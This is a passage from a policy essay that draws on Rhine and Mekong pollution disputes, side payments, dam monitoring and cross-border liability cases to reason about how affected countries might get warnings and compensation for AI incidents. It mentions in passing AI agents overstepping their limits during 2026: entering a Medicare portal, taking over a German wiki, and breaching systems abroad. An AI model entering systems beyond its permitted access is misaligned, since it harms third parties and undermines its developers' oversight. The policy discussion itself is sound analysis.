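The United States briefly had a national rule as well. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training very large models and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some American models before release, but under voluntary arrangements with the companies.

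The timing matters because most of the known accidents of 2026 happened during training or testing. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so a report at release would have come too late. Only the EU's notice and California's reports on internal use, among those in the table, have deadlines that do not depend on a release, and the EU's notice contains little about what the company plans to do with the model. China requires an assessment before a public launch, but not for a model that a company only tests internally.

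None of these rules gives other countries a right to be heard. Public reports reach foreign governments, much as notification of a project on a Mekong tributary does, but no company or government has to wait for their comments. Laos or Kenya could read the same Californian report, but no one would have to answer their questions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something much stronger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law he outlined would require the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. It would also let the government block risky training and make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

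The proposal would fix two weaknesses of the Mekong procedure. Reviewers would not depend on documents the developer chose to submit, and the authority could say no. The 60-day waiting period is shorter than the Mekong's six months, but it would come before the step that worries Amodei most, whereas Laos had workers on site during the consultation. Whether 60 days is enough depends on how much access the evaluators have from the start.

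Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic could indeed afford evaluators and delays more easily than a new competitor. But a wait that applies only to the strongest models would fall mainly on Anthropic and its closest rivals. The more important problem for other countries is that the developer state would hold the power to block. Australia would benefit from a careful American decision, but it would have no right to request one or to see the evidence.

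### Who heard first about the weakness in encryption

A recent case shows how governments and companies choose whom to warn when no rule tells them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret.

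Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. After hearing from the Americans, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Neither the companies nor the British agency saw an immediate threat to the public.

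It makes sense to start with a small group because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leaked method could help attackers everywhere before anyone had replaced the old encryption. Security researchers routinely tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. River warnings don't carry this risk, because knowing about a spill does not help anyone cause another.

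But almost every country relies on the same kinds of encryption, so nearly all of them are downstream. On the Danube, a fixed table sets out who receives a warning. Here the companies chose to warn the United States, which chose to warn Britain. Other governments may have had private briefings, but the public record does not show which. The NSA, the first recipient, also had mixed interests because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. It could benefit from learning of a weakness a few weeks before others.

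The companies could not safely have given every government the mathematics, but the useful advice was to switch to the newer standards sooner. Both companies have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Advice to switch early reveals much less than the method does, and a government can act on it without knowing which algorithm is weak. An agreed procedure could therefore send the technical details to a few agencies able to check them and the advice to all countries at the same time.

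## Getting upstream states to cooperate

Most governments had no way to make Anthropic, OpenAI or the United States tell them about the weakness in encryption. Downstream states on rivers often depend just as much on a neighbour's goodwill. They have tried paying the upstream state, asking it for data, observing it from outside, and putting pressure on it through trade or a more powerful country. Each approach has helped on the Rhine or the Mekong, but usually late and by less than the downstream state wanted.

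### What restraint costs and who benefits

An upstream state that restrains its industry bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to the states downstream. For example, a mine might be able to stop polluting a river for €40 million a year, while its pollution costs the country downstream €100 million a year.

| Outcome (millions of euros a year) | Upstream country | Downstream country | Both together |
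|---|---|---|---|
| The mine pollutes | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| The mine stops, and nobody pays its country | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| The mine stops, and the downstream country pays 60 | +20 | −60 | −40 |

If the mine stops, the downstream country gains €100 million and the upstream country loses €40 million, so without a payment the upstream country keeps the mine running. If the downstream country pays it anything between €40 million and €100 million to stop, which economists call a side payment, both countries are better off than they are with the pollution.

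A penalty of more than €40 million would have the same effect, and so would a large enough benefit to the upstream country itself. It will restrain the mine if

p + s + r > c

Here c is the cost of restraint, p is the payment, s is the penalty that the country avoids, and r is anything else it gains, such as cleaner water at home or its neighbours' goodwill.

Payments and penalties depend on data and outside observation, which the formula leaves out. A downstream country cannot sensibly pay for a cut in pollution, or punish the lack of one, if it cannot tell whether the cut has happened. It also rarely knows c. The upstream country knows much more about its own costs and has a reason to overstate them when someone else is paying.

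### Sixty kilograms of salt a second

In the early 1930s two men from the Dutch water companies visited a French pipe factory and noticed suspiciously large pipes. A group of potash mines in Alsace was buying them to send its waste to the Rhine. Dieperink (2010) traces 73 years of the resulting dispute in *International water negotiations under asymmetry*.

The mines produced potassium chloride for fertiliser. More than half of the rock they dug up was ordinary salt, which the mines had been dumping in heaps up to 30 metres high. Salt from the heaps was getting into the local groundwater, so the French authorities let the mines discharge it into the river. This protected drinking water in Alsace but made the water saltier downstream in the Netherlands, which takes about 65% of its fresh water from the Rhine. Salty water tastes bad, corrodes pipes and harms greenhouse vegetables.

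France and Germany at first denied that the Dutch had much to complain about and blamed the salt problem on the low-lying Dutch delta and its brackish groundwater. Joint research by the Rhine commission at least settled where the salt in the river came from. In 1960 the Rhine carried 265 kg of chloride a second into the Netherlands. The mines contributed 85 kg, the French and German soda industries 55 kg, Ruhr coal mines 45 kg, and sewage and natural sources 80 kg.

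Agreeing on the sources did not reduce the salt. The Dutch also looked for something to trade in European farm policy, but they and the French mostly wanted the same things, so the Dutch offered money. In 1972 ministers agreed to cut the mines' discharge by 60 kg a second and to share the cost. The Netherlands, the victim of the pollution, paid the most at 34%, while France and Germany paid 30% each and Switzerland 6%. The shares reflected both how much each country polluted and how much it wanted the cut.

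| Year | What the governments agreed or proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | France stores 60 kg a second on land from 1975, for 100 million francs (€15 million) | France rejects one site after another, and the estimated cost rises about fivefold |
| 1976 | A treaty commits France to injecting 20 kg a second deep underground and cutting another 40 kg later | Alsatians protest; in 1979 the French government decides not to submit the treaty to parliament, and the Dutch recall their ambassador |
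| 1985 | The treaty enters into force | The rock at one site cannot absorb the salt, and protesters occupy the other |
| 1987 | France stores 15 kg a second at the mines and counts 5 kg from a factory that has closed | France meets the first target, a decade late |
| 1988 | France proposes to store the full 60 kg a second until 1998, for 816 million francs (€124 million) | The Dutch minister refuses |
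| 1991 | France stores salt only when the river is too salty, for at most 400 million francs (€61 million) | France stores about a fifth of the expected amount |

The Dutch had paid their share soon after signing the 1976 treaty, hoping to hurry France along. But the French government was also negotiating with people in Alsace, who did not benefit from a payment to the French state. They feared for their groundwater and felt that Paris had already burdened them with motorways and power plants.

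### The 1991 deal and the argument over the bill

By 1988 the Dutch were less eager for a salt agreement than before. Growers had switched to rainwater and hardier crops, and the minister preferred to spend the money on reducing more dangerous pollutants. But the drinking water companies still wanted an agreement, and one of them was building a plant that depended on the promised cuts in salt. Lawsuits by Dutch growers and water companies had also put pressure on France.

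The 1991 agreement kept the cost shares but changed what the money paid for. France would store salt only when the concentration at the Dutch border stayed above 200 milligrams per litre for more than 24 hours. Up to 100 million francs would pay for work in the Netherlands to stop brackish water from a polder flowing into a large lake, the IJsselmeer, beside a drinking water intake. That work alone would reduce the chloride in the lake by about 30 milligrams per litre. Much of the Dutch contribution would therefore be spent in the Netherlands.

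France had to store much less salt than expected, because other mines and factories were discharging less, milder winters meant less salt on the roads, and the river was rarely low enough for concentrations to pass the limit. Dieperink puts the average reduction from storage between 1991 and 1998 at about 3.8 kg a second. The highest concentration measured at the border fell from 305 milligrams per litre in 1992 to 111 in 2007, after the last Alsatian potash mine had closed in 2004.

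The Netherlands had paid 135.7 million francs in advance and wanted most of it back. The treaty priced storage at 61.5 francs a tonne. France argued that its actual costs should be used instead, which were much higher per tonne because it had prepared to store large amounts and stored little. The two countries took the dispute to arbitration under the Permanent Court of Arbitration (*Case Concerning the Auditing of Accounts*, 2004). The three arbitrators unanimously upheld the fixed price and ordered France to repay €18.1 million at once. France could keep another €1.5 million in reserve for later costs.

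The French arbitrator, Gilbert Guillaume, agreed that the text left no choice but called the result unreasonable. He estimated that the Netherlands ended up paying 21% of the real cost instead of 34%, and France 57% instead of 30%. He thought two friendly neighbours should have renegotiated once the forecasts proved so wrong.

The 1991 terms were much safer for the paying country than those of 1976. They fixed the price per tonne and the annual limits, and required France to return any money it had not earned. Under the 1976 treaty, France had held its neighbours' money for years without injecting any salt, and Switzerland took its contribution back in 1981.

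### Whether the victim should pay

Many Dutch critics objected that the agreements reversed the "polluter pays" principle, under which whoever causes pollution pays to prevent it or clean it up. The Netherlands also cited the principle during the arbitration. The tribunal replied that the principle appears in many treaties but is not part of general international law, and that these governments had chosen a different solution.

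In the mine example, the river can become equally clean whether the polluter or the victim pays. If the upstream country had to compensate its neighbour for €100 million of damage, it would rather spend €40 million on stopping the mine. Making the victim pay that €40 million instead is mainly unfair, but it can also create bad incentives. If a government pays one polluter to stop, others may demand money too, and an industry that might have cleaned up anyway has a reason to wait for payment.

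The case for paying is that the Dutch had no better option. They doubted that a court would find the discharges unlawful, and they had little else to offer France. Their share in 1972 was about €5 million, while a joint working group of the Rhine states had put the damage to the Netherlands at about €11 million. Such payments are also common. Dieperink cites a survey of 27 treaties on pollution flowing from one country to another, 22 of which involved side payments by the downstream state.

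Paying an upstream state to reduce harm suits an old, declining industry better than a growing one, because the payments will eventually end. The downstream state must also be able to afford them, as the Netherlands could when paying France. Cambodia could hardly pay China to run its dams differently.

### What China shares about the river

China has built 11 dams on its part of the Mekong, which it calls the Lancang. The countries downstream want to know when water is coming. Under a 2002 agreement, China sent the Mekong commission water level and rainfall data from two stations, but only in the flood season. In 2020 it agreed to send the data all year, which matters because dam releases change the river most noticeably in the dry months.

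By early 2022 China was supplying hourly water levels from gauges at Jinghong and Man'an, according to Dialogue Earth's *Lack of data on dam activity mars Mekong governance efforts*. It also gave notice of major changes at its dams, but it did not regularly share how much water each reservoir held or how much its operator released.

A gauge below a dam is an imperfect substitute for data from upstream, because it may not show which dam released the water. In October 2021, gauge readings at Jinghong suggested that the dam there had released stored water, but satellite images showed that its reservoir had gained water. The extra water had come from dams further upstream and passed through Jinghong. The flood downstream is the same either way, but a government relying on the gauge would have raised the release with the wrong dam's operator.

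In 2023 China promised to share more about how it operates the dams. As far as the public record shows, in 2026 it was still not sharing regular figures for each reservoir's storage and planned releases.

China has been more willing to share river levels than dam operating data. It loses little by sharing river levels, since Thailand measures the water itself soon after it crosses the border, and sharing them earns goodwill. Operating data could embarrass China by showing that a particular dam made a drought worse, and they also have commercial value to electricity companies.

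### Watching the dams from space

Outsiders can work out part of what China withholds. In April 2020, after a severe drought on the lower Mekong, Alan Basist and Claude Williams of the American consultancy Eyes on Earth published a study estimating how much water should have reached Thailand. They used data from years before the largest dams to calculate how satellite measurements of wetness in the upper basin related to the river's height at Chiang Saen, the first Thai station below China. They then used this relationship to predict the river's natural height there in later years.

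In the wet season of 2019, the Mekong was far below its predicted level. A study concluded that the upper basin had received plenty of rain and snowmelt, and that Chinese dams had held back much of the water. The US State Department helped pay for the study, and American diplomats publicised it.

China rejected the finding and said that Yunnan, the province where most of its Mekong dams stand, had also suffered from drought. The Mekong commission attributed the drought largely to a late monsoon and very low rainfall, and asked for more evidence. Independent researchers criticised the method because it inferred the behaviour of a whole chain of dams from one gauge and a simple statistical relationship. They did not show that the dams had no effect. The dispute was mainly about how much of the low water the dams explained, and operating data from China could have largely settled it.

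The Stimson Center, an American think tank, and Eyes on Earth then launched the Mekong Dam Monitor in December 2020. It follows individual reservoirs, so it depends much less on a prediction. Satellite radar, which works through cloud, measures each reservoir's surface area. Analysts combine this with a map of the valley's shape to estimate the water level and volume. A change in volume shows whether the dam is storing or releasing water. The monitor publishes the results and warns people around the border of Thailand, Myanmar and Laos up to 48 hours before a sudden change. The river there has sometimes risen by more than three metres in a short time.

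The exposure from the 2020 study may have affected what China discloses. Four months later, China announced that it would share year-round data, although the commission had been asking for years and the drought had increased the pressure. In September 2021, China and Myanmar also approved a joint study with the commission's members on the causes of droughts and floods. But around the start of 2021, the river below Jinghong fell several days before China notified the commission of a reduced flow.

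There is less evidence that exposure changed how China runs the dams. The Jinghong dam releases water when customers need electricity, often in the daytime, and the river below continued to rise and fall with those releases. In the wet season of 2021, Thai villagers saw sandbanks that normally appear only in the dry season. Publicity makes secrecy less attractive, but it doesn't reduce the value of generating electricity at peak hours.

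### Arsenic from mines beyond the government's control

Thailand's Pollution Control Department first found too much arsenic in the Kok river in March 2025. The Kok and the Sai rise in Myanmar and join the Mekong system in northern Thailand. The highest reading was 0.026 milligrams per litre, or 2.6 times the Thai standard, according to Xinhua's *Thailand, Myanmar agree on joint monitoring of border rivers* (2026). By late October 2026, only one of ten testing points on the Kok exceeded the standard, but all three on the Sai were still slightly above it.

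The mud on the river bed is more contaminated than the water, so clean water samples can be misleading. In April 2026 the department reported that mud near Chiang Saen contained up to 296 milligrams of arsenic per kilogram, more than nine times the danger threshold for aquatic life. TerraDaily's *Toxic 'time bomb' threatens Mekong river basin* describes this as the first detection in the Mekong itself, and quotes a fisherman whose customers had stopped buying his catch.

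Thai researchers trace the arsenic to mines in Myanmar's Shan State. The Stimson Center has used satellite images to count 833 unregulated mines across the Mekong basin, according to Mongabay's *Dangerous arsenic levels detected in Thailand’s Mekong mainstream for first time* (2026). Because 86 of them have ponds lined with distinctive blue tarpaulin, the center believes they extract rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric vehicles and wind turbines. More than half of the 86 opened between 2024 and 2026.

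The government of Myanmar cannot simply close the mines. It lost control of much of the country after the 2021 coup, and it does not control the main mining areas. The Straits Times' *Thailand moves to pin down source of Myanmar mine river pollution* (2026) explains that some of the mines belong to Chinese operators protected by the United Wa State Army, an armed group. Paying or penalizing the government may therefore not affect the people who run the mines.

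On 25 November 2026, 20 months after the first reading, Thailand and Myanmar agreed in principle to sample the rivers together. Each country would have four sampling points on the Kok and two on the Sai, 12 in total. They are to take the first samples between December 2026 and January 2027 and exchange data at least twice a year.

The agreement soon met resistance from Myanmar. At talks on 30 November, the Myanmar delegation declined to commit to closing suspect mines for six months and said it still needed its government's approval for the six points on its own side. Local media reported that President Min Aung Hlaing had refused to let Thai officials test water near the mines. On 5 December, Thailand's foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, insisted on joint tests inside Myanmar and asked for another meeting before the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand presses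 for December talks on joint river tests* (2026).

Even if all 12 points go ahead, river samples may not be enough. Thai researchers say they need samples from the mines to work out how much arsenic comes from each. Accounts also differ on how much the two sides have settled. After talks on 24 November, Yodchanan Wongsawat, a Thai deputy prime minister, said nobody had disputed that the source was in Shan State, according to Bangkok Tribune's *Thailand urges China to trace minerals sourced from Myanmar* (2026). Three days later he told Reuters that officials from Myanmar wanted more evidence and "kind of believe it's not their fault".

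### A ban on chemicals and an appeal to China

Thailand has therefore also tried other ways to influence the mines. On 21 November Yodchanan announced a plan to stop exports to Myanmar of chemicals used in rare earth mining. AsiaOne's *Thailand plans to block exports of chemicals used in Myanmar* (2026) quotes him describing the plan as part of "leveraging every possible avenue". A week later the prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said the ban would start on 30 November. It is unclear whether it did, because in early December Thailand Business News' *Thailand begins restricting mining-chemical exports to Myanmar as authorities intensify environmental enforcement* (2026) still described the government as preparing to implement it.

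Unlike talks with Myanmar, a ban like this raises the miners' costs whether or not any government controls them. But the miners may buy the same chemicals elsewhere, most obviously in China. In that case Thai exporters would lose business and the river would be no cleaner.

China has more influence than Thailand because it buys much of the rare earth output. Thai ministers say China has also acknowledged that private Chinese companies operate mines in the area. Thailand has asked Beijing to help identify the mines and trace their minerals. If Chinese buyers refused ore from polluting mines, the operators would lose their main customers.

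China's public position has changed over the year. On 31 May its embassy in Bangkok said that recent Thai reports showed the rivers generally met safety standards. Transborder News reported that environmental groups disputed this. In July the embassy supported a joint Thai and Myanmar investigation to identify who was responsible, according to Prachatai's *สถานทูตจีนตอบปมมลพิษลำน้ำสาขาแม่น้ำโขง* (2026). In November Anutin raised the matter with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and received a verbal promise of support, and a Chinese spokesman then said that China would send experts to join on-site investigations, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand to ban export of chemicals to Myanmar’s rare earths mines* (2026). Neither the promise nor the offer of experts commits China to stop buying from the mines.

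The Mekong commission has played a small part. It told reporters that it does not carry out independent field testing and had no confirmed evidence linking the pollution to mines in any particular country (Eco-Business, *Toxic arsenic levels detected in Thailand’s Mekong waters for first time*). Its April 2026 assessment used data that Thailand had collected and passed on (KPL, *MRC Steps Up Regional Action as Monitoring Highlights Localised Arsenic Concerns*, 2026). An earlier assessment had also found arsenic along the border between Laos and Myanmar, which the commission took as a hint of sources beyond national boundaries (Bangkok Tribune, *Toxic contamination in upper stretch of Mekong River moderately serious*). In August, experts from the member countries met to finish a preliminary assessment of heavy metals in the whole lower basin, with British funding (Agence Kampuchea Presse,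 2026, in Khmer).

The commission's caution is understandable, since its only detailed figures came from the country making the complaint, but it leaves Thailand without a neutral body to confirm its case. Myanmar is only a dialogue partner, so the Mekong Agreement's duty to stop a harmful activity when there is "proper and valid evidence" does not apply to it. The sampling agreement is between two governments and did not need the commission.

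### Who is upstream in AI

The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so those two are the upstream states for almost every other country. All the companies that have disclosed accidents in 2026 are American. Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, and once a model is released, the Chinese government has little more control over a user in Brazil than Myanmar's government has over a mine in Wa territory.

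The United States and China are both upstream and downstream of each other. An American AI agent can enter a Chinese server by accident, and an attacker can use a Chinese model against an American hospital. Each country therefore has a reason to accept a duty to warn if the other does too, much as Germany gains from Rhine rules that bind both it and Switzerland. Smaller countries have much less to offer in return, because few of them host a leading developer.

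The difficulty of the bargaining depends on what an affected state asks for. Promptly warning others about an intrusion takes a developer some staff time and causes it some embarrassment, so c is small and modest pressure may be enough. For slower or more restricted training, c is much larger. A government that restrains its companies also risks falling behind its rival, and no payment or penalty available to a country like Kenya could outweigh that risk. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could reduce the risk for both, because neither would have to hold back alone.

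Cash side payments make little sense here because the developers are far richer than most of their possible victims, and few taxpayers would accept paying OpenAI to warn them about its own agents. Affected states could instead offer something easy for them to provide, such as a common reporting form and deadline, so that a company would not have to satisfy twenty different rules after one incident.

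Outside observation has worked for AI roughly as it has for the dams. OpenAI discussed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, and outside researchers reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack from public traces. Reporters and researchers can make an incident public, but they usually see it only once an agent has left the company's own systems, and satellite images can't show what a model is doing during training.

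### What affected states can offer or withhold

Affected states have more to bargain with than their lack of AI companies suggests, because developers need customers, chips, electricity and data from abroad.

| What a state can offer or withhold | Who has most of it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to its market | The EU, India and Japan | Its own people and businesses lose the product, and an open-weight model is hard to keep out |
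| Equipment and parts for making chips | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | These states rely on American military protection, and much of the equipment contains American technology |
| Electricity and sites for data centres | The Gulf states, the Nordic countries and Malaysia | A developer can often build somewhere else |
| Data, such as health records or recordings of rare languages | Most states have some | Companies already hold a great deal, and withholding local data can make the product worse for local users |
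| Server logs after an incident | The country where the harm occurred | They exist only once an agent has already broken in |

Market access is the easiest of these to tie to reporting, because a government can make prompt warning a condition of doing business. Australia is doing this with its planned regulator and penalties. Public anger also had a quick effect there. OpenAI apologised and promised money five days after the breach became public.

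Restricting access to chips would be the most powerful form of pressure and the hardest to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Withholding either over a late incident report would be far out of proportion and would hurt the country that did it, so the threat would not be credible in a small dispute. It might matter in a serious one, for example if a developer state refused to stop a system that was repeatedly damaging hospitals abroad.

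A developer knows what its agent tried to do but often needs the victim's server logs to see what happened. An affected state could promise to share those logs quickly with any company that reports an incident immediately. The company would then benefit from giving an early warning (r in the formula), so the state wouldn't have to rely on punishment alone.

Customers sometimes have more influence over an upstream state than its neighbours do. Thailand had this influence over the Xayaburi dam in Laos until it agreed to buy the electricity. Governments that buy AI services for their ministries and hospitals are now in a similar position. They can write a duty to warn of incidents into those contracts before signing, without waiting for a treaty.

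### Washington, Beijing and the smaller states

The United States has been using its own bargaining power against foreign rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. A month later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against.

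The US government has become more interested in incidents since then, but mostly in learning about them itself. In October, the White House called for developers to disclose incidents immediately to federal officials, but the call did not cover reports to the governments of affected countries.

American control over chips also limits what other countries can risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that, since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an American licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Thailand Business News reported in December that the American chip curbs were testing Thailand's plans for data centres. A country in Thailand's position would think carefully before threatening an American developer over a late warning.

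China presents itself as a supporter of international cooperation on AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and it voted for the UN panel. But its incident rules require reports only to Chinese authorities, and it does not belong to the network of AI institutes that compare their tests. On the Mekong, China gave its neighbours a forum and data on river levels long before it promised anything about its dams. Other governments should judge a Chinese offer to cooperate on AI by what information it would require Chinese companies and officials to send, and how soon.

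The smaller states have not formed a common position. The EU is questioning the companies under its own law, Australia is writing a new law, and India has applied its six-hour incident-reporting rule to companies abroad. The UN panel and its accompanying yearly discussions give every government a seat but no right to information.

Downstream countries would have more influence if they asked for the same thing together. Suppose a duty to warn costs a developer €20 million a year, mostly for staff and searches of its logs, and each of ten small markets earns it €5 million a year. If one country imposed the duty alone, the company might leave. If all ten adopted it with the same form and deadline, the company would lose €50 million a year by leaving and save only €20 million, so it would probably comply. But an eleventh country could stay out and still benefit from the safer practices, without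 risking a quarrel with Washington as the other ten had.

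## Who pays for damage across a border

Even if ten countries jointly required developers to report incidents, somebody would still have to pay for damage already done. None of the three river commissions has a compensation fund or the power to award damages, and the Rhine convention does not specify which country's courts should hear a private claim, as Jung points out in *Transboundary Water Pollution in Private International Law* (2025). Victims have had to go to ordinary courts or rely on the polluter's goodwill, and many recovered little or nothing.

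### Suing a state or suing a company

A government that carelessly lets a factory poison its neighbour's water breaks a duty to the neighbouring state, and international law requires it to make good the damage. Only the injured state can bring that claim, and no international court can hear it unless both states have consented. The factory's owner is liable separately, under national law. Anyone the factory has harmed can sue the owner in an ordinary court, even if the government supervised the factory perfectly.

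Victims usually cannot sue the foreign government in their own courts. Jung explains that when an authority fails to supervise a polluter, it has acted as a sovereign and can claim immunity abroad. A company generally cannot claim immunity, even if a state owns shares in it.

Governments rarely sue each other over pollution. During the dispute over salt in the Rhine, some lawyers proposed taking France to the International Court of Justice. Dieperink writes that the Dutch government declined because the outcome was unclear and it did not want to spoil relations with France. If Australia wanted to sue the United States there over an AI incident, it would probably also need American agreement, because the United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

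The Trail smelter arbitration is famous partly because few disputes have ended with one state paying another. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to the end of 1931. For later damage, the United States asked for about $2.1 million, including interest, and the tribunal awarded $78,000. The tribunal accepted the evidence of harm to farmland and timber but rejected the claims for livestock, town property and local businesses. It also refused to reimburse the American government for investigating the fumes.

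The ICJ was more generous about such expenses in 2018. Nicaragua had dug channels on Costa Rican territory beside the San Juan, a border river. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million and received $378,891, of which $236,032 was for expenses such as monitoring the site. A state might therefore recover what it spent investigating a foreign AI agent's actions, but only after showing that the developer state had broken a duty.

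### Dutch growers and the Alsace mines

In 1974 Dutch growers, supported by the environmental foundation Reinwater, sued the Alsace potash mines in a Rotterdam court over salt in the Rhine, without waiting for their government to act. The growers watered their greenhouse crops with Rhine water, and the salt reduced their harvests and forced them to buy desalination equipment.

The Rotterdam court ruled in 1975 that only a French court could hear the case. Under a 1968 convention between the members of the European Community, victims could sue "where the harmful event occurred". This could mean Alsace, where the mines discharged the salt, or the Netherlands, where it did the damage. The European Court of Justice's *Bier v Mines de Potasse* (1976) let the victim choose between them. The European court reasoned that covering only the place of the discharge would often add nothing to the victim's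 existing right to sue in the polluter's home country, while covering only the place of the damage could exclude a court close to the cause.

The growers could now sue in their own courts and in their own language. That right would have been much weaker if the polluter could have ignored a Dutch judgment, but the same convention required French courts to enforce Dutch judgments, with few exceptions.

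The growers won in the Dutch Supreme Court in 1988, 14 years after they had sued. Schultsz and Nieuwenhuis (1989), in *Kalimijnen*, explain how the court dealt with the mines' main defences:

- The mines had a French permit for the discharges. This did not protect them from a claim by people who had played no part in granting it.
- France and its neighbours had a treaty on the salt. It imposed duties only on the states, so it did not decide what the mines owed the growers.
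- Closing the mines would have cost jobs in Alsace. The court could ignore this because the growers had asked for compensation and not for an order to stop.
- The growers might have needed desalination equipment anyway, because seawater also made their water salty. They could still claim part of the cost, since they had bought it partly because of the discharges.

The mines had to pay only for their own share of the salt, which was between 14.5% and 17% in one water district and 8.8% in another, as van Dunné reports in *Alternatieven bij het vorderen van milieuschade* (2009). A grower who had spent 100,000 guilders on equipment could therefore expect between 8,800 and 17,000 guilders from the mines. The parties finally settled for 11 million francs, or about €1.7 million.

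### Claims that failed for lack of proof

Other Dutch victims, the province of North Holland and the city of Amsterdam, did worse when they sued in the French administrative courts. A court in Strasbourg awarded them just over 4 million francs in 2000, but an appeal court in Nancy found no causal link and overturned the award. France's highest administrative court upheld that decision in 2007.

In 1990 Rotterdam sued the mines over the clay they discharged along with the salt. Some of the clay settled in the port, where the city had to dredge it. On the way, it had picked up heavy metals from industrial areas such as the Ruhr, so the city also had to store it safely. The mines responded by bringing about ten other companies into the case as the source of the metals. Rotterdam had promised not to sue those companies, so it dropped the pollution from its claim and sued only over the clay itself.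 It first asked for about 27 million guilders (€12 million) and later, after a new expert report, for about €4.6 million. The Rotterdam court rejected the claim in 2008.

Van Dunné thinks the court misunderstood the statistics, but he had once advised the city. Either way, clay was much harder to trace than salt. Salt dissolves, so the experts could assume that a given discharge in Alsace added a given amount downstream, whereas clay sinks, gets stuck behind weirs and mixes with clay from natural erosion.

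Rotterdam achieved more by offering not to sue. In the early 1990s, major companies in Switzerland, France and Germany signed agreements with the city to reduce their discharges over ten to twenty years. In return, the city promised not to claim damages as long as they complied. Van Dunné, whose institute did the project's legal research, calls it a great success. The city took the mines to court because they had refused to sign.

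Affected states could offer AI developers a similar bargain by promising not to claim damages for minor intrusions that a company reports immediately. The promise would encourage reporting only if the company believed it might otherwise lose in court.

### After Sandoz and Baia Mare

Sandoz paid compensation of 43 million Swiss francs in Switzerland, France, Germany and the Netherlands after the 1986 fire, according to Swissinfo. In 1987 it gave another 10 million for research on the river's ecosystem, Schanda reports. Nobody held its managers accountable, and the only people charged over the pollution were two firefighters. Sandoz was rich and had a reputation to protect, and there was no doubt about where the chemicals had come from, which probably helped the victims more than any treaty did.

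Jung uses the fire to show what victims could do under today's rules. A French fisher who lost six months' income could sue in Basel or at home in France, choose between Swiss and French law, and sue the company's insurer directly. But a court at the place of the damage can hear claims only for damage done there, and indirect harm does not count. A German who fell ill after eating contaminated fish in Mulhouse would have to sue in France or Switzerland, even if the doctor's bills came in Germany. Private law also rarely covers harm to nature itself, so the fisher could claim for lost catches but not for the dead eels themselves.

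Hungary had a strong case after the cyanide spill at Baia Mare, but the company it sued was a poor defendant. It sued Aurul, which ran the gold plant, in Budapest in April 2001, after Aurul refused to settle. RFE/RL's *Hungary files suite for cyanide leakage* (2001) put the claim at 28.59 billion forints, about $102 million, for damage to tourism and the ecosystem and for restoring the rivers. The Australian company Esmeralda Exploration owned half of Aurul and the Romanian government owned 45%, according to Reuters' *Hungary claims $100 millon over cyanide river spill* (2001).

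Hungary also claimed A$181.7 million from Esmeralda, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Tisza claim* reported. But Esmeralda had already gone into liquidation, according to Water Power Magazine's *Hungary seeks pollution damages from Romanian mine owner*. Hungary appears never to have collected the money. It did not bring a case against Romania, although the Romanian state had licensed the plant and owned almost half of it.

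A Romanian father and son who lived near the plant took their government to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2009 the court found that Romania had failed to assess the plant's risks properly and to inform people living nearby. It awarded the two no damages, because they could not prove that the cyanide had made the son's asthma worse.

### The flood from Laos into Cambodia

On 23 July 2018 an auxiliary dam at the Xe-Pian Xe-Namnoy hydropower project in southern Laos collapsed. The flood killed at least 49 people in Laos and left thousands homeless. It then ran down the Sekong river into Cambodia, where thousands more had to leave their homes. South Korean and Thai companies owned most of the project, together with a Lao state company. Experts appointed by the Lao government concluded in 2019 that the collapse was not an unavoidable natural disaster. The South Korean builder disputed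 this.

The developers reportedly agreed with the Lao government to pay about 828 billion kip, then some $90 million, for victims and repairs in Laos. There is no public record of compensation for the Cambodian villages. Cambodia does not appear to have used the Mekong Agreement to ask for a joint finding on who was responsible. It had little reason to set a precedent, since it builds its own dams and canals.

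The villagers had no equivalent of the Bier rule. Even if a Cambodian court had heard their case, no regional treaty would have obliged courts in Laos, Thailand or South Korea to enforce its judgment.

### A liability treaty that only Hungary ratified

European governments tried to prevent another case like Hungary's. In Kyiv in May 2003, more than 20 of them signed the Kiev Protocol, which supplements two UNECE treaties. It covers industrial accidents that harm people in another country through shared waters.

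Under the protocol, the operator of a plant pays for the damage whether or not it was careless, which lawyers call strict liability. A few exceptions apply, such as war and sabotage that got past proper security. Victims can claim for injuries, damaged property and lost income from using the water, and authorities can claim for emergency measures and restoration. The operator must have insurance or a similar guarantee. Its strict liability is capped at up to 40 million Special Drawing Rights (an international unit of account), or about $55 million in 2003, depending on the dangerous substances at the site. If the operator or anyone else was careless, they are liable without a cap.

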